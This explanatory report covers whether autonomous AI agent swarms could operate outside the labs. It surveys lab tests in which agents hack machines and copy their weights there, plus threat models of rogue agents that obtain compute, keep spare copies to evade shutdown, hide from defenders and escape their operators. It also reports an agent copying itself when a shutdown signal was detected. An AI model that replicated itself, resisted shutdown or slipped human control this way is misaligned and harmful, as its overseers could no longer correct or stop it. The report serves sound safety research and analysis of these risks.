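# Could autonomous swarms of AI bots spread outside the laboratories, and what would limit them?

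## What an AI bot swarm is and what it needs to run

An AI bot swarm is a group of AI agents that work toward a shared goal and pass information or tasks to one another. Each agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and take actions. Most swarms have an owner who starts them, pays for them and can turn them off. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* gives the example of a hospital whose agents retrieve patient records and coordinate admissions. A self-operating swarm would have no owner. It would obtain its own computing power and access to a model, and it would keep running whether or not anyone wanted it to.

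The possibility became urgent in 2026 because agents coordinated outside the bounds of a test. In the most visible case, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, estimated in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap household devices.

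### Models, harnesses and agents

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Running the model to produce output is called inference, and the program that loads the weights and answers requests is called an inference server. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell remote access through a cloud model API, which customers use with a secret key. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

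The computer needs enough memory to hold the model, plus a bit more for the text in progress. A model stored at 16 bits per number takes two bytes for each parameter (each of the numbers in the file), so a model with 500 billion parameters takes about 1 terabyte and one with 9 billion takes about 18 gigabytes. Quantization shrinks the file by storing each number in fewer bits, usually with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, the 9-billion-parameter model takes about 4.5 gigabytes.

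On its own, a model only turns text into more text. The harness is the ordinary software that connects it to anything else. It sends the model a goal and a list of tools. The model's output names an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The harness carries it out, adds the result to the text, and sends everything back for another round of inference. An agent is this loop, and every round needs a working model running on some computer.

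A good harness can make up for considerable weakness in a model. Models small enough to run on a single GPU (the kind of processor that runs most large models) tend to lose track of earlier discoveries and retry things that have already failed. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a harness that stores discoveries and supplies technical facts the model lacks. With it, a single-GPU model spread from machine to machine on an isolated test network. The researchers suspect that small models did badly in earlier evaluations mostly because they lacked information, since the same models seemed to make good decisions once they had it. If this hypothesis is right, testing a model without a harness understates what it can do with a good one.

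OpenClaw is an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. Its users typically run it on their own computers, according to Axios' *The bot population bomb*, and it relies on bigger models such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek for its reasoning. The essay *Personality self-replicators* says that OpenClaw agents differ from one another only in a handful of text files, totaling about 50 kilobytes, which hold their instructions and character. Everything else is either free to download or on someone else's machine. OpenCoworker, a similar harness described in *Issue 357* of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, works with a key from any of several model providers or with a model on the user's own computer. An agent's files, harness and model can therefore be in different places under different owners, each able to interfere with only one part.

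### How a swarm differs from a botnet

A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without human action. A botnet is a network of infected devices under common control. The two often go together because a worm is one way to build a botnet. Mirai, the botnet whose attack in 2016 knocked Amazon, Reddit and Twitter offline for many users, consisted of devices such as home routers and internet-connected cameras.

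The devices in an ordinary botnet follow fixed code. The botnet's designers choose in advance which weaknesses it can exploit and which machines it can run on. The 2017 worm WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days, but it could exploit only a finite set of flaws, and patching them was enough to interrupt it. Guan and colleagues call this fixed design "encoded logic" and contrast it with "generated logic", where a model examines each target and devises an approach while the program is running. If defenders patch one flaw, the model can look for another way in.

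Agents in a swarm can also learn from each other's failures. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told CBS News that a swarm "divides the work, leaves notes for the next agent" and changes its approach when something blocks it. Swarms are not inherently rogue. In a test that SecurityWeek reported, Anthropic ran a swarm of 45 agents from start to finish. The agents looked for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, and a common forum let them share findings and specialise.

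Some writers use "swarm" more loosely. The worm paper, in a passage that the newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes, describes a swarm as "a decentralized collective of independent agent replicas". Such a swarm is strong mostly because many copies try at once, even though any single attempt is likely to fail. Copies that never exchanged anything would be closer to an ordinary worm outbreak, only better at improvising. The copies in the experiment did depend on each other, because those on weak devices sent their queries to copies on machines with GPUs.

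In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a study of Mirai, says he expects improvisation by AI to change "the economics between attackers and defenders" rather than produce attacks of an unknown type. Mirai already ran on many kinds of device with different chips, but a person had to adapt it to each new chip architecture, at minimum by recompiling the code. AI might take over that work, though Bailey doubts that Anthropic's experiments demonstrated this convincingly.

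Bailey also objects to the word "worm". He thinks a real AI botnet would behave more like a dropper, malware that gets onto a device and then installs other code. Each device would receive a small coordination tool that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network, and few devices, if any, would hold a whole agent with its own model. His correction seems fair. It implies that counting infected devices would overstate the size of such a swarm, since many of them would do no reasoning of their own, and that the number of machines running the model would be a better measure.

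### Three places to get the reasoning

A swarm can use a model on a provider's computers, run open weights on datacenter processors that it has rented or stolen, or run open weights on the devices it infects. The options differ in who can stop the swarm, and those that let it copy itself more easily also make it easier to stop.

An agent can copy itself most easily when it uses a model through a cloud API. It puts its small files on a new server, downloads the harness and keeps sending requests to the same provider. *Personality self-replicators* allows a generous 1 megabyte for these files and estimates that uploading them would take about a second over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second. A 1-terabyte weights file would take about nine days over the same connection. An agent of this type is called a personality replicator because it copies its instructions and memory but not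 the model. An agent running on Claude or GPT cannot copy the model because it cannot access its own weights. When Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested such agents for self-replication, it had them install an open-weight model on the target machine instead, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains. The copies therefore ran on a different model from the original agent.

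An agent that runs on a hosted model is easy to copy, but it depends on the model's provider. Someone must pay for each request, and the money can come from the agent's own earnings, its user's credit card, or LLMjacking, which is the use of somebody else's model access at their expense. The provider receives every request and can revoke the agent's key. *Personality self-replicators* describes this as only a partial remedy, because an agent can switch providers or disguise its requests, and because open-weight models that can sustain a long-running agent will become more common.

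A swarm that runs an open-weight model on datacenter processors doesn't need a model provider. Guan and colleagues designed their worm this way. When it took over a machine with a GPU, it installed a local copy of the model, and that machine then ran the model for copies of the worm on weaker devices nearby. They conclude that centralized safety controls, such as refusing service or limiting the number of requests, become "structurally irrelevant". That is correct for controls at the model's developer, but a GPU still belongs to someone. A hosting company can close the account of a swarm that rents one, and the owner of a stolen one can disconnect the machine after noticing the intrusion. Powerful processors are also expensive, so their owners have some reason to check what they are doing.

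A swarm doesn't need a datacenter if the infected devices store the model's weights. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* uses the term weight-based replicator for malware that spreads the model together with the software to run it. Zhou and Freeman describe two versions: the worm carries its weights along, or each new copy downloads them again from a public hub. Downloading greatly reduces traffic between victims, but gives the hub's operators a chance to notice and refuse. The model's size is an obstacle to both versions. GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model that completed Anthropic's simplified replication test unaided, has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte. Models small enough for cheap devices could not yet complete the test.

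The three options are not mutually exclusive, and Anthropic's researchers do not claim to know which would prevail. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes them imagining a slow "digital slime mold" on poorly secured devices, a skilled hacking model that breaks into datacenters, and a model that scams people for computing credits.

| Where the model runs | Who could switch it off | What would survive |
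|---|---|---|
| On a provider's computers, through a cloud model API | The model provider; whoever pays the bill; the host of the agent's files | Instructions and memory, idle until the agent finds another model |
| On rented or stolen datacenter processors | The hosting company or the owner of each machine | Copies on other machines, plus weaker devices that can still reach one of them |
| On the infected devices | Each device's owner; the internet provider that connects it | Every device that nobody has cleaned or cut off |

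### Who is in control

How far a swarm operates outside lab-controlled deployments depends on who owns the computers, who pays for the model, and who can stop it. In a fully lab-controlled deployment, the AI company fills all three roles. Each role can pass to someone else separately, so many arrangements fall between full lab control and none.

A company's test agents remain largely under its control even when they reach systems they should not. Such agents are usually said to have "escaped", but that word describes only what they can reach. In one case, Anthropic told its model Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, so it could reach outsiders' systems. Anthropic still supplied every round of inference and could end the test once it noticed the connection.

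*Personality self-replicators* gives the example of a user who asks her OpenClaw agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, the agent uses her login to rent a server and start a second instance. She pays for the server, a hosting company owns it, and she, the host and the model provider can each stop the instance. Nothing bad has happened, but if she forgets about the second instance, it will keep running unsupervised for as long as her payments go through.

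A criminal's agent runs on computers that partly belong to victims, and the criminal or another victim pays for the model. The criminal can stop the agent, and so can the provider if it uses a cloud model. If the criminal runs an open-weight model, no model company can stop it. Such an agent is outside the labs' control, but police can still arrest its operator, and the operator can run out of money. *The bot population bomb*, which was about legitimate businesses, called running swarms of agents "expensive and exhausting".

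The most autonomous kind of swarm has no operator. It runs on its victims' computers and electricity, and no single person can stop all of it. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Stickland and colleagues created in 2025, divides autonomous replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, copying onto new computers, and persisting there. A criminal can help an agent with any of these using a credit card and an evening's work, but a swarm with no operator has to do all four without help.

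A swarm could come to run without an operator in two ways. Palisade Research's paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), separates worms that people release on purpose from agents that replicate on their own initiative, and holds that the latter face additional barriers. The distinction matters a great deal for prevention but less once a swarm is spreading, because a released worm can lose its operator. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a worm with enough local inference may keep working after the original attacker is gone. Its copies would then have no operator, even though their code had not changed.

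### Building, spreading and lasting

Press reports often merge three questions: whether anyone can build such a swarm, whether it would spread on real networks, and whether it would last once people tried to remove it. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, as saying that the world is rapidly approaching a point where no one could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy its weights to thousands of computers. This argument assumes that an AI able to copy itself would also spread, and concludes that no one could then remove it. Palisade's experiments support the claim that an AI can copy itself.

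In the same article, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, likens many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects a less frightening outcome in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. He disputes the inference about spread but not the copying result, and he says the research is still valuable. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* add that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would generate a lot of suspicious traffic. This is a strong objection for a large model that carries its own weights, but it is weaker for a 4.5-gigabyte file and doesn't apply to 50 kilobytes of text.

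Of these questions, whether a swarm could last has the least direct evidence. *Import AI* took the worm experiment as a sign that agents might carve out "their own ecological niches" beyond human control. But Guan and colleagues had seeded their network with known vulnerabilities, so the experiment is a poor guide to how a population would fare against people who were patching machines and disconnecting them. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* paper treats the worm as a serious threat but predicts that familiar measures would break its paths: dividing networks into segments, revoking stolen credentials, isolating infected machines and patching.

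The replicators that copy themselves fastest may not last longest. A personality replicator could copy itself in seconds but lose access to its model as soon as the provider revoked the key. The device-based replicator that Zhou and Freeman have in mind might take days to double, but it would have no central point where it could be shut off.

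## Threat analyses: the capabilities a self-operating swarm would need

Researchers listed what an AI would need to survive on its own well before any model came close to managing it. In 2023 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA). Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, count a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

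- make money, whether by freelance work or by crime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights and harness on new machines, and improve itself;
- notice that a strategy is failing and switch to another.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape from a developer off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful after someone had leaked or stolen a model. Escape is also irrelevant for open-weight models, so the 2023 definition fits the present situation rather well.

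The researchers built four simple agents on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them 12 tasks. Some were steps in replication, such as setting up an open model on a rented server or writing a script that restarts the agent whenever its machine reboots. The researchers picked tasks they judged easier than real ARA, so failure would be good evidence that a model was far from it, though success would prove much less. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In a phishing exercise targeting a consenting student, one agent took more than a hundred actions but researched a different person with the same name. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from ARA, but warned that the next generation might not be. The models are now more than three years old, so the scores are mostly of historical interest, but the list of abilities remains more relevant.

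Anthropic's version of the idea, quoted in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), puts more emphasis on hacking and deception. It also includes "surviving autonomously in the absence of human intervention to stop the model", which is much easier than surviving on the real internet, where people would intervene.

### A benchmark or a threat?

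Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that ARA deserved far more attention as a danger in its own right. He wrote that if a GPU costs $1 an hour and an agent can earn $1 an hour around the clock, "something like an exponential process" follows. But $1 an hour only keeps one copy running, and growth needs a surplus. An agent that earned $1.10 an hour could pay for another copy's first hour after ten hours of saving, while one that earned 90 cents would stop once its savings ran out. A small difference in earning power therefore determines whether the population grows or dies out, and the margin would probably shrink as more copies competed for the same work.

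Segerie expects the number of copies to level off. He worries that the population would then be like an endemic virus, since a single surviving copy could start it again. He concedes that early versions may be dumb enough for people to stop. He estimates a 60% chance of a gradual, irreversible loss of control once agents can adapt fully and resist shutdown.

A commenter under the post took the opposite view, arguing that such agents would live on the fringes of society, constantly fighting off attempts to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading labs with far less computing power, and once they spent large sums they would also have to fool law enforcement. The commenter thought superintelligent systems might manage this, but with models of roughly human ability was more worried about the millions of copies that people would deploy deliberately, some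 of them on very sensitive work. The commenter said researchers had introduced ARA mainly as a concrete benchmark that roughly tracks other dangers, and that people had lost sight of the difference between this and a threat model. The commenter added that "Paul", presumably Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2023 paper, regretted how far people treated ARA as a threat model.

This objection seems strong against the claim that rogue agents would become powerful, but weaker against the claim that they would survive. A swarm could keep occupying neglected machines without keeping up with the labs, though falling behind would eventually hurt it because defenders would have better models to hunt it with. Another participant replied that rogue agents could also interfere with a deliberate slowdown of AI development, and guessed that quite powerful ones might make a serious attempt at a slowdown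 about 20% less likely to work.

METR used the stronger term in its November 2024 post *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. It has since looked at the setting that worried the commenter more, which is inside AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from agents used there, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part.

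### Infrastructure, coordination and money

In March 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, a much fuller account of what independent operation would involve. The report describes a "HACCA", a system that runs whole cyber campaigns by itself at the level of a top criminal or state-linked group. At a minimum, a HACCA should match about ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to $1 million on an operation. The report's rough guess is that such systems could become possible around the end of the decade.

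A swarm could fall well short of this demanding standard and still keep running on badly secured machines, so the report's hardware estimates are probably too high for a swarm that only survives. The five "core tactics" that Ee and colleagues identify apply to both kinds of swarm. A human operator could do some of the work in each tactic, but contact with an operator leaves traces that investigators can follow, so even criminals and governments have a reason to give the system more autonomy.

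**Infrastructure.** Assuming a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters, Ee and colleagues estimate that an initial setup might take tens to hundreds of H100s (Nvidia datacenter GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each), plus tens to hundreds of virtual machines for the agents themselves. An operator could arrange all of this before launch, but an agent on its own must already be running on somebody's computers before it can look for others.

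Ee and colleagues sketch one way around this. An agent that earns money for its owner secretly diverts some of it, rents servers and copies itself there. To copy itself, the agent needs access to its own weights, which is trivial for an open-weight model. A closed model would have to break into the systems that store its weights, unless its operator had already given it access. Hardware should also become less of an obstacle over time. The report cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls two- to threefold each year, with the caveat that the trend may not apply to the skills a HACCA needs.

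**Coordination.** Ordinary botnets often take orders from a central controller, so defenders can cripple them by taking it down. Agents could instead pass messages among themselves and make decisions by something like a vote, leaving no single point of failure. They would need secure communication and a shared memory that stays up to date across many machines. They would also have to avoid disrupting each other's operations, which Ee and colleagues treat as an open question.

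File size makes coordination even harder. WannaCry's program was about 3.6 megabytes, whereas the weights of a leading open model take up hundreds of gigabytes. A swarm using a large model would therefore probably place only a small program inside a victim's network and have it send its observations to a "remote brain" elsewhere. Bailey, the Mirai researcher, expects a real AI botnet to work in much the same way. If defenders cut the connection, the small program loses access to the model's reasoning. Models of 1 to 10 billion parameters might eventually let the program make some decisions locally, though they would still use noticeable memory and processing power. A human operator can act as the controller, but investigators would then look for that person.

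**Money and computing power.** Ee and colleagues think the easiest ways for an agent to get computing power are renting cloud GPUs on demand and stealing access to someone else's cloud account. Theft suits an agent whose main skill is hacking, but a sudden jump in usage can reveal the theft, and the provider can then revoke access. Renting openly requires passing identity checks. The agents that Black and colleagues tested in RepliBench could navigate a cloud provider's interface but failed those checks completely. An AI agent also can't hold a traditional bank account, because it isn't a legal person.

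Cryptocurrency removes part of the difficulty of obtaining computing power. The exchange Coinbase has a payment protocol that lets agents buy computing power for their own inference, and Hyperbolic, a cloud provider that works with it, claims to have hundreds of H100s for rent. That is far fewer than the big cloud companies have, but about as many as the report estimates a first HACCA might use.

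The agent would still have to earn the money. One of the report's examples is Truth Terminal, an experimental language model with an online following. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000, and a cryptocurrency token created by an anonymous user made it a millionaire on paper. Much of this came from novelty, and thousands of copies seem unlikely to repeat it. North Korean operatives may be a better guide to earning money from ordinary work. They got remote IT jobs at more than 320 companies and used AI for most of the tasks, but they still needed people in the United States to look after the laptops. The agent could also make money through crime, but it would then have to launder it, which Ee and colleagues consider the main constraint on criminal income. Help from a person with identity documents and a payment card would remove most of these problems.

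### Could anyone stop a rogue agent from renting GPUs?

Commenters on Segerie's post disagreed about this step. One side granted that it would be hard to stop agents from committing crimes for money, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power. This side argued that a rogue operation would be easier to detect the more copies it ran.

The other side replied that a ban would have to cover everyone who buys or rents even one machine with eight H100 GPUs, an ordinary product. Each machine has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. One participant supposed that a future model might take up 5 terabytes even at 4 bits per number, and would therefore need 8 to 12 machines. The machines would not need a special high-speed link, because each could hold a slice of the model and pass on only the intermediate result for each token (a word or part of a word).

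Another participant considered a larger case, a 10-terabyte model split across 20 machines. At 32 kilobytes per token, a link of 1 gigabyte per second carries at most about 30,000 tokens per second. If half of that rate is achievable, each machine would run at roughly 20–25% of its capacity. The participant called the connection "sort of borderline" but thought it would probably work. Performance could be much worse with a less reliable connection or a model that activates a smaller share of its parameters for each token.

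Someone in the thread then said they had rented three eight-H100 machines the week before without an identity check. Together, those machines have 1.92 terabytes of GPU memory. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that completed Anthropic's simplified replication test, needs about 1.5 terabytes at 16-bit precision, or under 400 gigabytes at 4-bit. The 16-bit version would fit across the three machines, and the 4-bit version would fit on one.

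One anecdote from a legitimate customer shows that a check which would be easy to impose may not exist, but it doesn't show that an agent could do the same at scale. The two sides disagreed partly because one was describing what governments could do if they tried and the other what sellers do now. The participant who argued at greatest length that agents could survive, by splitting into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, accepted that the world could shut them out of most of the GPU supply. That participant claimed only that agents of about human ability would be difficult to eliminate completely. If that's right, controls on GPU rental would limit the size of a swarm without necessarily ending it, and they would do little against one that ran on infected household devices.

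### Avoiding shutdown and adapting

Ee and colleagues expect a HACCA to put survival ahead of secrecy, because it can recover from being noticed but not from losing every copy. It would try to survive mainly by keeping spare copies in several places and replacing accounts as providers close them.

**Avoiding shutdown.** A spare copy is only useful if it can run when everything else has gone, so it has to include the weights or be able to download them again. Moving a terabyte between machines is slow and conspicuous. Each extra copy also gives defenders another chance to capture the weights and study them for weaknesses. Copies that share one hosted model avoid both problems, but they all stop if the host cuts them off.

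Defenders must distinguish the agent from legitimate AI workloads, trace it to particular machines and act before it moves. To remove a widely distributed system permanently, they would need cloud companies, police forces and governments with competing interests to cooperate. An operator can make the system resilient with far fewer resources by restarting it after a takedown, though this carries some risk of exposure.

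**Adaptation.** A swarm that never changed would become less effective as defenders learned how it behaved. It could improve without changing its model by rewriting the harness, sharing discoveries among copies or using more inference for each decision. These methods take fairly few resources, but they mostly bring out abilities the model already has.

Training can add new capabilities. Ee and colleagues say that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) might take thousands of GPU-hours even for a moderately sized model. A swarm with 100 H100s could use 5,000 GPU-hours in about two days, so fine-tuning seems feasible if the swarm can spare the processors and find suitable data. Training a better successor from scratch is implausible for a rogue deployment, according to the report. The computing alone costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model.

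An operator can test changes privately and release an update once it works. A swarm that modifies itself in the field has no such protection, so a bad change could expose or break it. Ee and colleagues therefore consider adaptation much more important for independent systems than for those with an operator.

### How an operator could lose control

The report gives three ways a HACCA could escape its operator's control. The first is misalignment, where the system's goals diverge from the operator's. In the report's example, an operator aims a HACCA at another country's military network, but it also gets into civilian computers and knocks hospitals offline. The second is adversarial exploitation, where an enemy feeds the agents false information or takes over their command channel and turns them against their operator. The third is multi-agent failure, where each agent works as designed but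 small errors compound, much as happened with automated trading systems in the "flash crash" of 2010.

None of these routes leads automatically to a self-operating swarm. A hijacked system has a new operator, at least at first. A misaligned one still has to cover its costs, and Ee and colleagues think that early HACCAs would struggle to do so and might stop running before they caused much damage. A rogue system would also have to stay rogue, although its objectives could drift, possibly towards something less harmful, and its developer could try to reprogram it or shut it down. Some malware, including WannaCry and the Mozi botnet, has contained a kill switch, and a rogue HACCA would have to lack one or disable it.

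The report is less reassuring about later systems, which may become able to cover their own costs without much warning and could become difficult to shut down soon afterwards. Even then, Ee and colleagues think steady pressure from the authorities could hold the population down. In this outcome, which they call the "roaches of the internet", HACCAs overrun unprotected machines but don't expand much beyond them. These judgements rest on analogies with botnets and cybercrime, so they are weaker evidence than a test would be.

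### Influence swarms

Some swarms would spread messages instead of software. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes groups of agents that run fake personas on social media with "minimal human oversight". The agents have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives in varied styles, adjust to how people react and work across platforms.

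Schroeder and colleagues compare AI swarms with operations that depend on human labour, such as the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues don't attribute this entirely to technical shortcomings, but they think AI could overcome the limits on cost and pace. One adversary could run thousands of personas, try many versions of a message and quickly repeat whatever worked.

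A swarm with minimal oversight can still have a person who chooses its goal, pays for the model and replaces accounts that platforms close. In a supervised influence swarm, the agents must coordinate and adapt to some extent, and the operator can do the rest. An unsupervised swarm would also need its own hosting, income and supply of accounts, so it would face the same obstacles as a HACCA. Evidence that influence swarms exist would therefore be of little use in judging whether a swarm can run without an operator.

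Schroeder and colleagues do raise one possibility relevant to loss of control, which is that large groups of agents might develop their own norms and abandon their designers' constraints. This resembles the multi-agent failures in the HACCA report.

Influence swarms depend both on wherever their models run and on the platforms where they post. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to watch continuously for statistically unusual coordination, with public audits. They doubt voluntary measures would be enough, since fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They also expect attackers to adapt, so they aim to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover, without promising to keep them out altogether.

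A human operator could supply any of the capabilities in the table. A swarm without an operator needs all those marked "yes" at the same time, so its weakest capability limits how far it can get.

| Capability | To start | To spread | To last | What an operator could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model it can run or reach | Yes | Yes | Yes | Download the weights or open an account with a provider |
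| Computers to run on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rent and set up servers before launch |
| Income, if it pays for computers or a model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pay the bills and pass the identity checks |
| Installing itself on new machines | No | Yes | Yes, to replace lost copies | Install each copy by hand |
| Coordination among copies | No | Helpful | Helpful | Act as the central controller |
| Recovery from shutdowns | No | Helpful | Yes | Restart the system from a backup |
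| Adaptation to new obstacles | No | Helpful | Yes | Test updates in private and send them out |

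## Laboratory tests of agents that copy themselves to other machines

Researchers have tested agents' ability to install copies of themselves on new machines more directly than any other capability a self-operating swarm would need. In the earliest tests, the agent already had access to the machine that would hold its copy, but in the main tests of 2026 it had to break in first. Researchers did a different part of the agent's work in each test, so the success rates mean little unless the reader knows what the researchers supplied.

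### Copying to a machine the agent already controls

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, could start working copies of themselves. They put each model in a harness that could run commands and told it to replicate itself "as a running instance on the local device". A trial succeeded if it ended with a second inference server and a second agent program that could keep running without the first. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine.

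The "local device" was the machine on which the agent was already running. The researchers had seen an agent copy itself to a second computer in early experiments, but for safety they ran the ten repeated trials on one isolated machine. The agent therefore had no security to get past, and the test mostly measured its skill at system administration. It had to find its own files, identify its two parts, a model server and a harness, and start a second copy of each. In three trials, Llama never worked out how to do this. In one failed trial, an agent identified a possible conflict between two programs and shut down its own model server, which stopped the agent from running.

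Pan and colleagues also describe an agent that copied itself to avoid shutdown. The agent did not devise this plan itself, because the researchers had added code that detected the shutdown signal and instructed the agent to replicate first.

The team's larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, followed in March 2025 and covered 32 models with ten trials each. This time the copy had to run in a separate container, a lightweight virtual machine with its own GPU. The agent had to log in with details given in the prompt, transfer its files, notice that the list of required software was incomplete (the researchers had removed items on purpose), and get both the model server and the harness running within a time limit.

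Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The best two, built on Mistral Large and Qwen 2.5 32B, succeeded in 70% of trials. Qwen 2.5 14B, which can run on a mid-range PC, succeeded in 30%. Success correlated with scores on LiveBench, a broad benchmark of general ability (the correlation was about 0.69), so copying doesn't seem to be a special skill that a developer could leave out. All these models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

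The Fudan results were surprising at the time because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own, stronger models could do only a few of the steps. The Fudan team attributed the difference to the companies' harnesses, and had modified its own to make the model plan three steps ahead. This is plausible, given how much a harness can help a weak model. But the tasks also differed. For instance, OpenAI's included work with a Bitcoin wallet, while the Fudan agents only had to present a password they already had.

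Pan's earlier tests did not include breaking into another machine, but his recent ones do. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that models needed only a little prompting to hack into remote systems and copy themselves there to gain resources. The article links the older result, in which 11 of 32 systems copied themselves, to prompts like "prevent yourself from being killed", but the main trials in 2025 used a plain order to replicate. That result therefore doesn't show how many systems would choose to copy themselves without being told to.

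### RepliBench and the two-year trend

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the steps of replication separately. Its benchmark, *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, groups 86 tasks into 20 families across four domains: resources, weights, copying and persistence.

The five models that Black and colleagues tested in 2025 could start servers at a cloud provider, write programs that spread by themselves, and extract model weights protected by simple security. Their main difficulties were passing identity checks and setting up deployments that would keep running reliably. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but that they were improving quickly and might need only a little human help.

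Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models, had a "pass@10" score above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. Pass@10 is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the score is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which reaches 50% when *p* is only about 6.7%. A swarm could tolerate that success rate on a task it can retry without consequences, but it would do much worse on an identity check if the provider blocked applicants after a few failed attempts.

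The UK AI Security Institute has since run 11 of the 20 evaluations in this suite on models going back to 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The leading models did best on simplified versions of the early stages (obtaining money and computing power) and worst on replicating onto the new computers and keeping access to them.

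This is a steep rise, but the 60% is an average over separate tasks, so it is a poor guide to the chance of completing them all. A real replicator has to complete every stage in order, without anyone noticing. If four independent stages each worked 60% of the time, all four would work in about 13% of attempts. The average can also be high even if models fail a task that every later stage depends on. The UK AI Security Institute thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. That judgement covers models released up to October 2025, and given the trend, it may soon be out of date.

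While scores rose, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the capability less weight in their safety rules. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a Palisade Research paper, Anthropic first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then only as a checkpoint, and in 2026 removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards. The paper also reports that OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

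### Breaking in first: Palisade's experiment

Palisade combined hacking and copying in a single test in May 2026. Its researchers built web applications and planted one of four common kinds of weakness in each. They gave the agent its target's address and told it to break in. The agent had to find the weakness, use it to get login details, take full control of the machine, and install a model and a harness there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

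The three results that attracted the most attention all come from the same target, the easiest to compare across models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse the task, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single datacenter GPU, also reached 33%.

Of these three results, only Qwen3.6-27B's is literal self-replication. It put its own weights on the new machine and started them, so the copy could do whatever the original could. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can't reach their own weights, instead installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which succeeded 19% of the time on the same target. The 81% success rate therefore applies to a single generation, because the agent that achieved it left behind a less capable one. This is a reason for caution about the growth simulator that Palisade built from its measured rates.

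Refusals also affect the success rate. GPT-5.4 declined more than half of its runs and succeeded in 15% of all runs, including those it declined.

| Model driving the agent | Weights it installed | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
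| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Leaving refusals out makes sense when estimating what a criminal could do, because refusals depended on how the researchers framed the task and a criminal can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing. The last column is the better guide for an unattended chain of unmodified models, because a copy that refuses ends its branch of the chain. The samples are also small. With 48 runs, the 95% interval for Qwen3.6-27B's rate is about 22% to 47%, so its tie with GPT-5.4 may be partly due to chance.

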